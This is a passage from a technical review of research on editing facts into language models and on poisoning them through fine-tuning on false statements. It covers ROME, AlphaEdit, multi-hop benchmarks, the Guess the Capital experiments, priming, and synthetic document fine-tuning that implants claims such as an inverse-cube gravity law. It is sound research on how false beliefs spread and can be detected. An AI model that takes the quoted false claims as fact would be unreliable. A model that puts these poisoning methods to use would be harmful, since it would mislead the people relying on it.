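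AlphaEdit, from Fang and colleagues (2024), limits the damage more strictly. If the columns of K₀ are existing keys, an update Δ with ΔK₀ = 0 leaves their outputs unchanged, because (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀. AlphaEdit multiplies the update by a projection matrix that keeps only the directions in which the existing keys have no component, known as their null space. Real keys have a small component in nearly every direction, so in practice the method keeps the directions where those components are close to zero, as estimated from a sample of text. Slocum and colleagues later chose AlphaEdit as the direct-editing method to compare with synthetic documents.

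None of these methods includes a step that would make an edit propagate to related answers. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, describe this as an identifiability problem. Many settings of the weights give the new answer to the target prompt but differ in their answers to other prompts. Fitting the target doesn't select the setting that also gets the edit's consequences right, so whether related answers are correct depends on the method's side effects and on what the model could already do.

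### The first results on RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Cohen and colleagues tested MEND, ROME and MEMIT on four open models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. Of the 4,000 edits in RippleEdits, about 2,300 to 2,600 per model survived their filters. Because these exclude failed edits, accuracy on the target question was 100% by construction. Average accuracy over the six criteria was between 38% and 66%, even though those averages include the other names of the subject, where every method scored at least 86.8%. The results for GPT-2 XL show the harder criteria separately:

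| Criterion | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Compositionality I (passes through the new object) | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Compositionality II (ends in the new object) | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Relation specificity (other facts about the subject) | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where ROME scores 37.6%. Filtering left only facts that the model had known before the edit, so the model got more than 60% of them wrong afterwards. On CounterFact, whose neighbour questions keep the relation and change the subject, ROME lowered the same model's score by less than three points. An edit triggered by the subject's name would be expected to produce this pattern.

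With ROME on GPT-J, logical generalisation was 53.8% for edits to randomly chosen facts but 5.5% for edits to facts about popular subjects, perhaps because more facts depend on an edit to a popular subject.

Zhong and colleagues found an even wider gap with MQuAKE's counterfactual edits. Each case involved up to four edits, and they edited the model afresh for each case. For GPT-J, the results were:

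| Method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original facts) | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Vicuna-7B behaved similarly. Having the model write out its reasoning helped most with ROME, though accuracy was still half its level before editing. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the methods hard-code an answer and don't integrate it with the model's other knowledge. They also tested edits based on real changes, such as new heads of government. Models edited with ROME and MEMIT recalled every edited fact, but multi-hop accuracy fell from 34.3% to 0.3%. With MEND, it fell to 16.0%. When the MEND-edited model wrote out its reasoning, accuracy was 38.2%, compared with 46.8% before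 editing.

Both groups compared editing with methods that don't change the model's weights. Cohen and colleagues began the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. Averaged over the benchmark, this scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA. In samples of failed answers, LLaMA declined to answer in 71% of cases with the prompt and 45% with ROME, and ROME produced more wrong or irrelevant text. Zhong and colleagues built MeLLo, which stores the edits in a list outside the model. The model splits a question into steps, answers each one provisionally, and checks the answer against the most relevant stored fact. On GPT-J, MeLLo's accuracy was 38.9%, almost as high as before editing, but only 14.2% when the list held the edits for 3,000 cases.

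*RippleCOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added worked examples of multi-step reasoning to the prompt. On MQuAKE's counterfactual cases, GPT-J scored 81.7% with these examples, 67.2% with "Imagine that" alone and 18.1% with ROME. The examples came from MQuAKE itself, which probably made the task easier. On RippleEdits, GPT-J scored slightly higher with ROME (48.4%) than with the worked examples (47.5%), and only 26.1% with "Imagine that". A model may therefore have all the facts a question requires and still need help combining them, whether the new fact is in its weights or in the prompt.

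### Writing the same fact in several layers

In January 2026, *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* examined why ROME fails on two-hop questions, again with GPT-J. One of its example questions is which country the tallest building in the world is in. Editing the first fact might make the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, changing the answer to France. Editing the second might place the Burj Khalifa in Spain. The experiment used 240 questions with an edit to the first fact and 359 with an edit to the second, and the prompt discouraged the model from writing out its steps.

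Whether the earlier or later layer worked better depended on which fact was edited. Editing the first fact gave 28.3% accuracy at layer 5 and 3.3% at layer 20, while editing the second gave 3.9% at layer 5 and 10.0% at layer 20. The study's explanation is that a model works out the bridge entity in its early layers and looks up the second fact later. If the Burj Khalifa's new location is stored in layer 5 and the model only identifies "Burj Khalifa" several layers later, it has already passed the edit. Biran and colleagues (2024) call this "hopping too late". An editor who doesn't know which questions people will ask can't choose one layer that suits both kinds of edit.

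Edits at later layers depended more on the prompt's wording. After an edit to the first fact at layer 5, the model answered a reworded target question correctly 92.5% of the time, compared with 31.7% after an edit at layer 20. The subject's key also varied more with wording at later layers. The average cosine similarity between keys from the original and reworded prompts (1 means the same direction) fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

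Edited models also tended to give the intermediate answer instead of the final one, such as "Eiffel Tower" when the question asked for a country. To measure this, the experimenters removed the intermediate answer from the model's predictions and counted the correct answers again. For edits at layer 5, the count rose from 85 to 121, the same number the unedited model got right without this removal. In many of these cases, then, the model probably ranked the right country just below the new object.

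The proposed remedy, redundant editing, computes the same edit separately for several layers and loads all the edited layers into one model. The version with the highest two-hop accuracy used layers 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20:

| Measure | Layer 5 only | Six layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop accuracy, edit to the first fact | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| Two-hop accuracy, edit to the second fact | 3.9% | 39.8% |
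| Average of the two | 16.1% | 31.6% |
| CounterFact neighbourhood score | 76.3% | 17.0% |
| CounterFact fluency | 620.9 | 289.8 |

The average nearly doubles, but all of the gain comes from questions whose answer is the new object. A model that outputs "Spain" too readily will do well on those, and accuracy on the untouched first fact suggests that this happened. It fell from 74.9% to 50.1% after six-layer edits to the second fact, so the model couldn't name the tallest building in about half the cases. The neighbourhood score from 100 CounterFact edits also suggests that the model overproduces the new object. Some of the improvement may be real chaining, but these figures can't separate it from repetition. Shi's proposal to write facts the way models read them is another attempt to repair two-hop recall.

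Huang and colleagues tested a method on 200 MQuAKE cases with Llama-3-8B that edited the requested fact together with the other changed facts in its chain, without training on the multi-hop questions. Its average score was 9.4% higher in relative terms than the strongest competitor's, and the advantage grew from 6.3% on two-hop questions to 15.8% on four-hop questions. The score only compares the probabilities of the old and new answers, so the edited models may have generated fewer correct answers than it suggests.

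### Newer models in ordinary conversation

The low scores on MQuAKE come from models that are several years old, and often from tests that ask for an immediate answer. Ye and colleagues edited newer models and asked them multi-hop questions in the normal chat format, with no further instructions. A second model rated how well each reply agreed with the new fact, and they converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. After editing with ROME, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.0, Mistral-7B 64.6 and Qwen3.5-9B 65.8. Scores with MEMIT were a few points lower for each model, and the unedited models scored between 3.4 and 6.4.

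These are average ratings, so they can't be compared directly with MQuAKE's percentages. For Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of replies received full marks and 24.2% received none, so the model mostly either used the new fact throughout its answer or ignored it. It reasoned through the first fact and then the second in 81.3% of its correct answers, similar to the unedited model's 75%. Once the model has written down the new fact, the rest of the question requires only ordinary reasoning from text, which is also why putting a fact in the prompt works so well. Ye and colleagues don't report how the models score on the same kind of question about unedited facts, so it's unclear how much of the remaining shortfall comes from the edit.

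Better reasoning didn't stop edits from affecting related answers. When a prompt asked about another property of the edited subject, Llama-3.1-8B ranked the new object above the correct answer in 57.4% of cases after ROME and 72.9% after MEMIT, up from 2.2% before editing. For the same relation with a different subject, the rates were 15.5% and 18.3%, up from 10.4%. Part of this may come from the very large steps ROME and MEMIT take when searching for the new value, a setting most later methods copied. These steps push the subject's hidden state far outside its normal range. With smaller steps, plain MEMIT did better on every measure than MEMIT-LTI, a variant with extra constraints meant to prevent this kind of overfitting.

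Training can also enable a model to apply new facts to related questions nearly as well as when the facts are in the prompt, if the training data include such questions. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained Qwen3 on stories built around the new facts and on multi-hop questions about them. On MQuAKE questions of a kind absent from training, the model scored 82.8%, compared with 91.2% when the prompt supplied the right facts. The trained model's score is far above the results for direct editing, but direct editing uses only the triple, without practice questions.

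### Facts that work in one direction only

An edit can also fail when a question reverses the subject and object of the edited fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* acknowledges that ROME edits a fact in only one direction. A model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. This is unsurprising because the edit responds to the key for "Space Needle", and a prompt that mentions only Seattle doesn't produce that key.

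Models also often fail to learn the reverse of a fact from ordinary training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models then failed to answer who composed Abyssal Melodies. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts, naming a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. The failure concerns recall from a model's weights, since models can usually reverse a statement that is in the prompt.

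Later work suggests that models fail on reversed questions largely because of the word order in their training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and performance on reversed questions improved greatly. False sentences that always put France before Berlin might therefore change the answer to "What is the capital of France?" but not to "Berlin is the capital of which country?", while sentences in both orders could change both answers.

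### When the right consequences are unknown

All these scores depend on someone knowing what should follow from an edit, and Hase and colleagues object that often nobody does. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, for instance, many possible worlds would be consistent with that change. Other consequences are matters of degree. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but even experts might disagree about how much.

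MQuAKE also has this problem. One of its edits makes James Watt the creator of *WALL-E*, but the answer marked correct still relies on Watt's real employer, the University of Glasgow. A Watt who made a film in 2008 can't have lived in the eighteenth century and might well have worked for Pixar, yet a model that reasoned this way would be marked wrong.

RippleEdits and MQuAKE test only the strict consequences of an edited fact and hold every other fact fixed, so that each question has a definite answer. This leaves out the looser consequences, which make up much of what a false belief would change in practice.

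Hase and colleagues instead specified the surrounding world. They generated 204 million tokens of text about an artificial world in which, for example, a person's place of education makes certain occupations more likely. They trained a small model on this text from scratch and calculated what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after each edit. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but kept the old occupation. Across all edits that should have changed a downstream answer like this one, the model gave the new fact 100% of the time and the correct downstream answer 1% of the time. The model had only 83 million weights and lacked some basic logical abilities, so the 1% figure is weak evidence about larger models.

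Still, the objection can't explain the poor results, because the consequences were well defined both in the artificial world and in Zhong and colleagues' tests of real changes, where, for instance, a new prime minister has a known spouse. Edits barely propagated in the artificial world. In the tests of real changes, they barely propagated with ROME and MEMIT but propagated more with MEND.

### From single edits to poisoned data

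*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) comes closest to directly testing malicious use. It inserted misinformation with both weight edits and prompts. The models, which included GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B-chat, usually adopted the false fact but did much worse on multi-hop questions that depended on it, and the gap was larger in smaller models. Together with the chat results from Ye and colleagues, this suggests that a false fact may affect more related answers in a model that reasons better, so defenders can't rely on the low multi-hop scores of 2023 for reassurance. Correct answers to entailed questions also don't show that the underlying fact is intact, since a model can state a false fact when asked directly and fail to use it elsewhere.

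Single-triple benchmarks don't measure how much training text a model needs to learn a false fact, because the editing method keeps adjusting the model until the fact takes hold, and RippleEdits then discards the edits that failed. A model trained on a false document may not learn the fact, especially since the document competes with true ones on the same subject. But the document may also vary the wording, state the fact in both word orders and explain why it is supposedly true, none of which a bare triple does. Any of these could make the fact affect more related answers than an edit would.

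The pattern of spillover may not carry over to fine-tuning either. ROME and MEMIT mostly damaged other facts about the same subject, as expected, because their edits use a key built on the subject's name. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same edits, the model preferred the new object in 88.2% of questions about other properties of the subject and in 92.2% of questions about the same property of other subjects. A tester relying on the ROME results would have checked the Space Needle's other properties and missed most of the damage to other buildings.

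## Fine-tuning on repeated false statements

It is harder to predict which other answers will change after fine-tuning on false sentences than after a ROME edit, because only the ROME edit is aimed at one layer and one subject's name. Experimenters have looked for changes in answers about related topics, in a guessing game that depends on the false fact, and in sentences that share only a theme with the fine-tuning text.

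### One wrong detail in an otherwise true text

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, took true articles and altered one detail, such as a date, a place or a name. In one example, Nvidia's founding year changes from 1993 to 1990 wherever it appears, and the rest of the text stays true. They turned the altered texts into question-and-answer pairs, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them with LoRA, and asked the model repeatedly about the altered detail. Their measure is the rise in the error rate:

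ΔE = (wrong answers / questions asked) − (error rate before training)

The experiment paired each of ten widely discussed topics with a rarely discussed one from the same field, such as Nvidia with the chip maker Lattice Semiconductor. With 200 false samples, ΔE reached 34.9 percentage points for the widely discussed topics and 53.6 points for the rare ones. The true gap may be wider, because a model that already makes more mistakes about rare topics has less room to get worse on them.

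Peng and colleagues suggest that a model stores common knowledge redundantly, so that some copies survive the false training. Their comparisons fit this idea. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights had a higher ΔE than models with 70 or 72 billion, 37.2% higher for widely discussed topics and 63.6% higher for rare ones. ΔE was also higher in models that developers had compressed by removing weights. This evidence is indirect, because larger models differ from smaller ones in more than redundancy.

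Adding 49 or 99 parts of ordinary Wikipedia text for each part of false text weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it or the gap between common and rare topics. At 99 to 1, the plotted rise for widely discussed topics stays below about 20 points. The added text was general, so this doesn't show what happens when true statements about the same fact compete with the false ones. *Layer of Truth*, by Churina and colleagues, tests that case.

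Errors also spread to related topics. False training that raised the error rate for Nvidia by about 42 points also raised the rate for its rival AMD by about 15. Training on 200 false samples about a widely discussed topic raised the error rate for widely discussed related topics about four times as much as for unrelated ones. False training on rare topics raised the error rate for the topic itself by about 65 points, but for related topics by less than 7.5. A model is therefore more likely to adopt a false statement about an obscure company, but one about a famous company affects more of the model's other answers. The title of Zhang and colleagues' study, *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, describes the same pattern.

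The comparison with unrelated topics shows that general damage can't fully explain the result for AMD. But any intensive training on Nvidia, even on true statements, might disturb the model's answers about similar companies, and the experiment lacked the matched control needed to test this. ΔE also counts every wrong answer, so the 15 points don't show whether the model transferred the false details about Nvidia to AMD or became less accurate in general about AMD.

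### Why similar facts are at risk

A simplified model of learning shows why errors would spread to similar topics. Suppose, as in ROME, that a weight matrix W converts a key k into a value. One training step towards a false value v changes W by γ(v − Wk)kᵀ, where γ sets the size of the step. For another fact with key k′, the output then shifts by

γ(v − Wk)(kᵀk′).

The factor kᵀk′ measures how much the two keys overlap. If the model represents Nvidia and AMD similarly, a step that changes its output for one also changes its output for the other, while a fact with an unrelated key barely changes. ROME's formula includes a correction, C⁻¹, that reduces the effect on keys common in ordinary text. Plain fine-tuning lacks this correction, which may partly explain why it did more damage than ROME to neighbour questions in Ye and colleagues' tests.

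The formula also explains why repetition matters. Each repetition of the same false detail pushes the output in the same direction, while random errors tend to cancel out. Peng and colleagues found that, in mixtures with 99 parts clean text, 200 samples with one consistent error raised the error rate more than 200 samples with random errors did, by 32.8% in relative terms for widely discussed topics and 65.4% for rare ones.

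Kaplan and colleagues tested the role of overlap more directly by teaching models facts about invented places. After learning that the city-sounding "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When random identifiers replaced the invented names, the models forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. The damage depended much more on how closely the new names resembled existing ones than on how many facts the models learned.

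### Guess the Capital

Tian and Rizoiu's experiments use a guessing game called Guess the Capital. Each round has a board of eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. The trained model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities, without ever seeing the full board. A decoder then uses the answers to pick a card. Because the decoder is fixed, a different pick on the same board can only come from different answers.

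Every card has its own pattern of seven correct answers: yes where a question lists that city and no elsewhere. Any two patterns differ on exactly four questions. The decoder picks the card whose pattern has the fewest mismatches with the model's answers, so a single wrong answer never changes the pick. If the model answers as if the capital were Berlin on three of the four questions that separate Paris from Berlin, and answers the rest correctly, the decoder picks Berlin. An even split produces a tie, as in this illustration with three of the eight cards:

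| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| Paris (true) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Berlin (false) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Lisbon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 2 |

Every answer here is right for Paris, for Berlin or for both, but Lisbon fits equally well. The decoder breaks ties using the model's confidence in each answer, so it could pick Lisbon. One more mistake, on question 4 or 6, would make Lisbon the single best fit.

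The model doesn't write out its answers. For each list S, the experimenters calculate how strongly the model prefers the word "true" to "false":

ℓ(S) = log P(true | S) − log P(false | S)

They do the same for the other four cities and record a yes if ℓ is at least as high for S as for those four. Any general bias toward the word "true" affects both lists, so it cancels out.

In the runs with the two smallest models, the training text contained 465 true statements about the capital of each of 43 countries. For eleven of these countries, it also contained 1,000 more statements per country, which named a false capital in one run and the true capital in the matched control. In the run with false capitals, false statements about each of the eleven countries outnumbered true ones by about two to one. False statements made up about 35% of all the training text in that run, which is a very high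 dose. The training text contained no examples of the game.

The results for all eight models at 1,000 false statements per country, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Model | False capital preferred in direct probes | False capital picked in game: control → poisoned | Game accuracy: control → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
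| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B-A3B-Instruct | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The models differed little on the direct probes. In the game, some of the rises in false choices were small compared with the differences between training runs. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rise was 2.4 points and the standard deviation across runs was 3.4 points. But false choices rose and accuracy fell in all eight models.

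Model size doesn't explain the differences well. The smallest model was the most likely to pick the false capital, but Gemma was the second most likely, well above several smaller models.

### Where the false answer gets lost

In the direct probe, the model completes sentences much like those in the training text, such as "The capital of France is". In the game, the model receives the city names and answers whether the capital is among them. Tian and Rizoiu tested the smallest model in four formats. It preferred the false capital in 100% of two-way comparisons and in 94.5% of choices among eight cities. On a single yes-or-no question with a different answer for each of the two capitals, it gave the answer that matched the false capital on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for the truthfully trained models. In the full game, the false capital won 21.3% of rounds.

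Most of the drop therefore comes from the change in question format, before the decoder corrects any errors. This resembles the reversal curse, since the city's name is in the question instead of the answer. The small model is also poor at the game, with only 56.5% accuracy after truthful training, so its low rate of false choices is partly due to difficulty with the questions. That explanation works less well for Qwen3.5-9B, which reached 99.4% after truthful training and still rarely made choices based on the false capital.

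Doubling the number of false statements changed direct answers more than choices in the game. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of direct comparisons. With 1,000, they preferred it in 100%, but its share of game choices rose only from 17.7% to 21.3% in one model and from 4.6% to 5.6% in the other. Most of the effect on the game was already present at 500 statements. At 4,000 statements, the six models tested picked the false capital in 5.3% to 19.6% of rounds.

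False training also made the decoder pick unrelated cities more often, but apparently for different reasons in different models. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions that separate the true and false capitals, but rose slightly, from 73.1% to 76.2%, on questions that group them together. A conflict between the two capitals would produce this pattern, and it can lead to picks like Lisbon in the illustration. In a separate run, Gemma got worse at both kinds of question, falling from 86.8% to 73.7% on those that separate the capitals and from 89.3% to 70.2% on those that group them. Questions that group the capitals have the same correct answer whichever one the model uses, so Gemma's losses look more like a broader loss of the ability to answer these questions.

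### Passing the direct test

At 500 false statements per country, each of the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three training runs). In the smaller model, these cases included 26 switches to the false capital, out of 63 switches in all. In the larger model, such cases accounted for 12 of 18 switches, compared with an average of 1.5 between two truthfully trained models.

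In the smaller model, the excess transition rate was 6.1 percentage points for facts that passed the direct test and 6.6 points for facts that failed. In the larger model, it was 2.8 points for facts that passed and 0.9 for facts that failed. Both differences are too uncertain to mean much, but there is no sign that passing the test protected a decision. More detailed direct scores didn't consistently predict changes in the game either. Across settings, the rank correlation between the false capital's advantage in the direct test and the shift in the game ranged from −0.63 to 0.77. Later training on the true capitals can leave the same mismatch between direct answers and game decisions.

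Whether a false fact affects a related answer also depends on whether the model states that fact first. Tian and Rizoiu asked models for the currency used in a country's capital, without naming the city. When one poisoned model gave only the currency, it answered "Chilean peso" for Chile and "euro" for France. When the prompt asked for the capital first, the model named Berlin as the capital of Chile and gave the euro as the currency. For France, it named London and gave the pound sterling.

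Only four prompts, covering these two countries, met all the conditions for a clean comparison. When those conditions are dropped, the three poisoned models of this size gave the false city's currency or continent in 63 of 231 cases when they named the capital first, and in one case when they didn't. The truthfully trained models never did so either way. The longer answers show that a false capital can carry over into related answers once the model has written it down, as edited facts did in Ye and colleagues' chat tests. The short answers don't show that the model would be unaffected by the false fact in other reasoning, because it can recall France's currency without using its capital.

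### What general benchmarks can miss

Peng and colleagues found only small losses on general tests. After training on 250 false samples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 68.3% to 67.1% on MMLU, and the 70-billion-parameter version fell from 81.8% to 80.2%. They take this as evidence that the damage is localised. Without a matched control, it is unclear whether the losses came from the false content or from the extra training alone.

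Tian and Rizoiu had such a control. In their capital experiment, Qwen3.5-9B-Base's loss was 4.39 points against the original model but only 0.31 against the control. When they repeated the comparison with text that placed the spleen on the wrong side of the body, the losses were 8.0 and 0.21 points, respectively.

A control can also reveal a loss that comparison with the original model would miss. When the capital prompts included five worked examples, the original model scored 72.07%, the truthfully trained control 73.24% and the poisoned model 72.08%. The poisoned model nearly matched the original but scored 1.16 points below the control, more than chance variation among the questions would explain. However, results also vary between training runs. With another random seed, the control scored only 61.1%, 10.4 points below the poisoned model. One pair of models is therefore weak evidence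 about a difference of a point or less.

Broad tests also contain few questions about any particular fact. Only six of MMLU's 14,042 questions mention the spleen, and two of those are about its location. The poisoned model answered both correctly, although it preferred the false location in all 12 targeted comparisons. A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence about whether a model learned a false fact or how far the error spread to related facts. Training on false facts can also affect more than factual accuracy. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to assert a single false fact could increase harmful answers to unrelated questions, especially when the model still internally favoured the truth.

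### How a surprising word spreads

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied spillover from individual passages. They built Outlandish, a set of 1,320 short texts that range from true facts through fantastical stories and false encyclopedia entries to randomly shuffled words. Each text contains one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs and foods, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala", "electrician" and "ramen". There are 110 texts per keyword, so the context can vary while the keyword stays the same.

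The experimenters trained a separate copy of the model for each text. During ordinary training on instructions or Wikipedia articles, they replaced one of the eight examples in each batch with the text, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They then tested the model on sentence openings that shared the keyword's theme but had no logical connection with the text. In one case, a passage about hurricanes ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. After training, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water. In one completion, polluted water is often muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion".

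Sun and colleagues call this priming. For each opening T, they divide the probability of the keyword x after training by its probability before training, then average over the openings:

S_prime = average over T of [P_after(x | T) / P_before(x | T)]

A priming score of 1 means no average change, and 10 means an average tenfold increase. The memorisation score is the same ratio for the keyword in its original passage. A high priming score doesn't always mean the model will use the word in its answers, because an increase from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100. A single opening can also dominate the average. If nine ratios stay at 1 and the tenth reaches 1,000, the score is about 101. But the team also sampled text from the models and found that the keyword appeared more often, sometimes in place of an answer the model had previously given with confidence.

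The probability that the model gave to the keyword in the new passage predicted priming better than seven other properties measured before training, including the text's length and readability. Priming was common when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was little priming above that level. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It appeared after just three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart.

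The ratio in the formula alone doesn't create this pattern, because for a given keyword and model, the test openings and their original probabilities are the same for all 110 texts. Differences between the texts must therefore come from what the model learned. The predictor measures surprise, so truth matters only indirectly. A true but unexpected statement could cause more spillover than a plausible false one.

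Priming was much weaker for openings on other themes, such as jobs or countries after a text about a colour. The overlap formula would predict this, and its other factor, v − Wk, would make a surprising statement produce a larger change. If the formula explains priming, then priming should grow as the model memorises the text. This happened in PaLM 2 during the first five training steps, but not in Gemma or Llama, and Sun and colleagues consider the mechanism unknown. Placing the text in the prompt caused much less priming than training on it.

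### Reducing the spread

One remedy is to rewrite the training text so that the keyword is less surprising. For example, a sentence that calls a ripe banana vermilion might first describe it as bright red-orange. Sun and colleagues applied this "stepping-stone" method to 48 texts, selected because they had caused the most priming for their respective keywords. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorised the original passages.

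The drop in priming after rewriting is also the best evidence that surprise helps cause priming, since the rewriting changed the keyword's probability but kept the claim. Some of the drop might have happened anyway, because texts chosen for extreme scores can score lower in a second run. That can't explain the whole drop, because ordinary paraphrases and added descriptions of the claim's consequences reduced priming less.

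The second remedy is to remove part of the weight update after training. The team found it by accident while checking how much of the update was necessary. Keeping only the largest 15% of changes preserved both memorisation and priming. Discarding the largest 8% left memorisation largely intact but reduced median priming by 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama. PaLM 2 also predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Nobody knows why the largest changes contribute so much to priming and so little to memorisation.

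Kaplan and colleagues reduced spillover during training with self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the answers it gave early in fine-tuning. This cut the loss of accuracy on existing facts from about 15 percentage points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

None of these results shows that a model can keep the useful consequences of a new fact while losing the harmful ones. The memorisation score only tests the original passage, and Sun and colleagues found that priming tends to increase along with transfer to rewritten versions of a text. A remedy that stops a model from using a word in unrelated sentences might therefore also stop it from using that word in answers where it belongs.

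### What each design can detect

Suppose a model learns from false text that Nvidia was founded in 1990, and then gives the wrong founding year for AMD, which was founded in 1969. If it answers 1990, both ΔE and a priming score could register the change. If it answers 1975, only ΔE could, because priming scores track only the new word. A game like Guess the Capital might miss both errors, since its questions are about the country whose capital changed, but it would show whether the false fact affected decisions about that country, which the other two designs don't test.

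Guess the Capital provides the strongest evidence of the three that false content caused a change, because it includes a matched control. Peng and colleagues provide better evidence about which topics are at risk, but can't separate the effect of false statements about Nvidia from the effect of heavy training on Nvidia. The Outlandish experiments compare many texts that share a keyword, so they're well suited to finding which passages cause spillover, but most of those passages don't change a specific fact whose consequences can be checked.

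The largest gap in the evidence concerns entailed questions, whose answers follow from the false fact. Peng and colleagues leave open whether models reason from the false fact, and the currency test provides only four fully controlled cases. The training material was also narrow, consisting of rewrites of the same articles, five sentence templates for capitals, or one passage shown repeatedly. A model trained that way has little opportunity to learn what else would be true if the false claim were true.

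## Training on many varied documents that assume a false claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on text that assumes a false claim and covers what else would be true if the claim held. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained this way often used the false claim in tasks several steps removed from it, while models whose weights were edited directly rarely did.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

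The process starts with a description of a world in which the false claim is true. For the claim that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios, the description names a discoverer, cites an analysis of 14 million trades, proposes a brain mechanism and mentions a hedge fund that profited from the effect. For the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a description could specify whether a year is still the same length.

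A language model then turns the description into training text:

1. It lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
2. It proposes specific documents of each type.
3. It writes each document in full, at an average length of about 500 tokens.
4. It criticises and revises the drafts.

Revising the documents helped most when it removed contradictions with the description and made the documents support the claim more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less, and a second round of revision didn't help further.

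In the main experiments, Slocum and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents and as many ordinary web pages. The web pages make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. The documents contain about 20 million tokens on a single claim, while Tian and Rizoiu's 1,000 sentences about a country's capital contain at most 20,000. Slocum and colleagues therefore used about a thousand times as much text on the claim, and their text was more varied.

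### Claims from plausible to absurd

The 24 claims fall into four classes, according to how strongly they conflict with what the model already knows:

| Class | Claims | What the claim contradicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Nothing in the training data | An uprising against Syria's Assad government failed in December 2024 |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Reports of a particular event | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
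| Subtle | 5 | Technical knowledge | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | 9 | Basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The experiment compared SDF with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for each claim, and the experimenters kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they split each description into single-sentence facts and used AlphaEdit to edit them all into the model. AlphaEdit limits weight changes to directions that barely affect existing facts.

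AlphaEdit is poorly suited to detailed claims. It needs a short subject and a short object, but a fact such as the margin by which Kansas voters passed an amendment needs a long phrase to make sense on its own. The edit then attaches to the whole phrase instead of the subject. Adding more rewordings of each fact didn't consistently help. AlphaEdit's poor results are therefore better evidence about editing complicated stories than about editing simple facts such as France's capital.

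### From a recipe to a maintenance budget

One of the egregious claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. Three kinds of test measured the claim's effect on answers progressively less related to the recipe.

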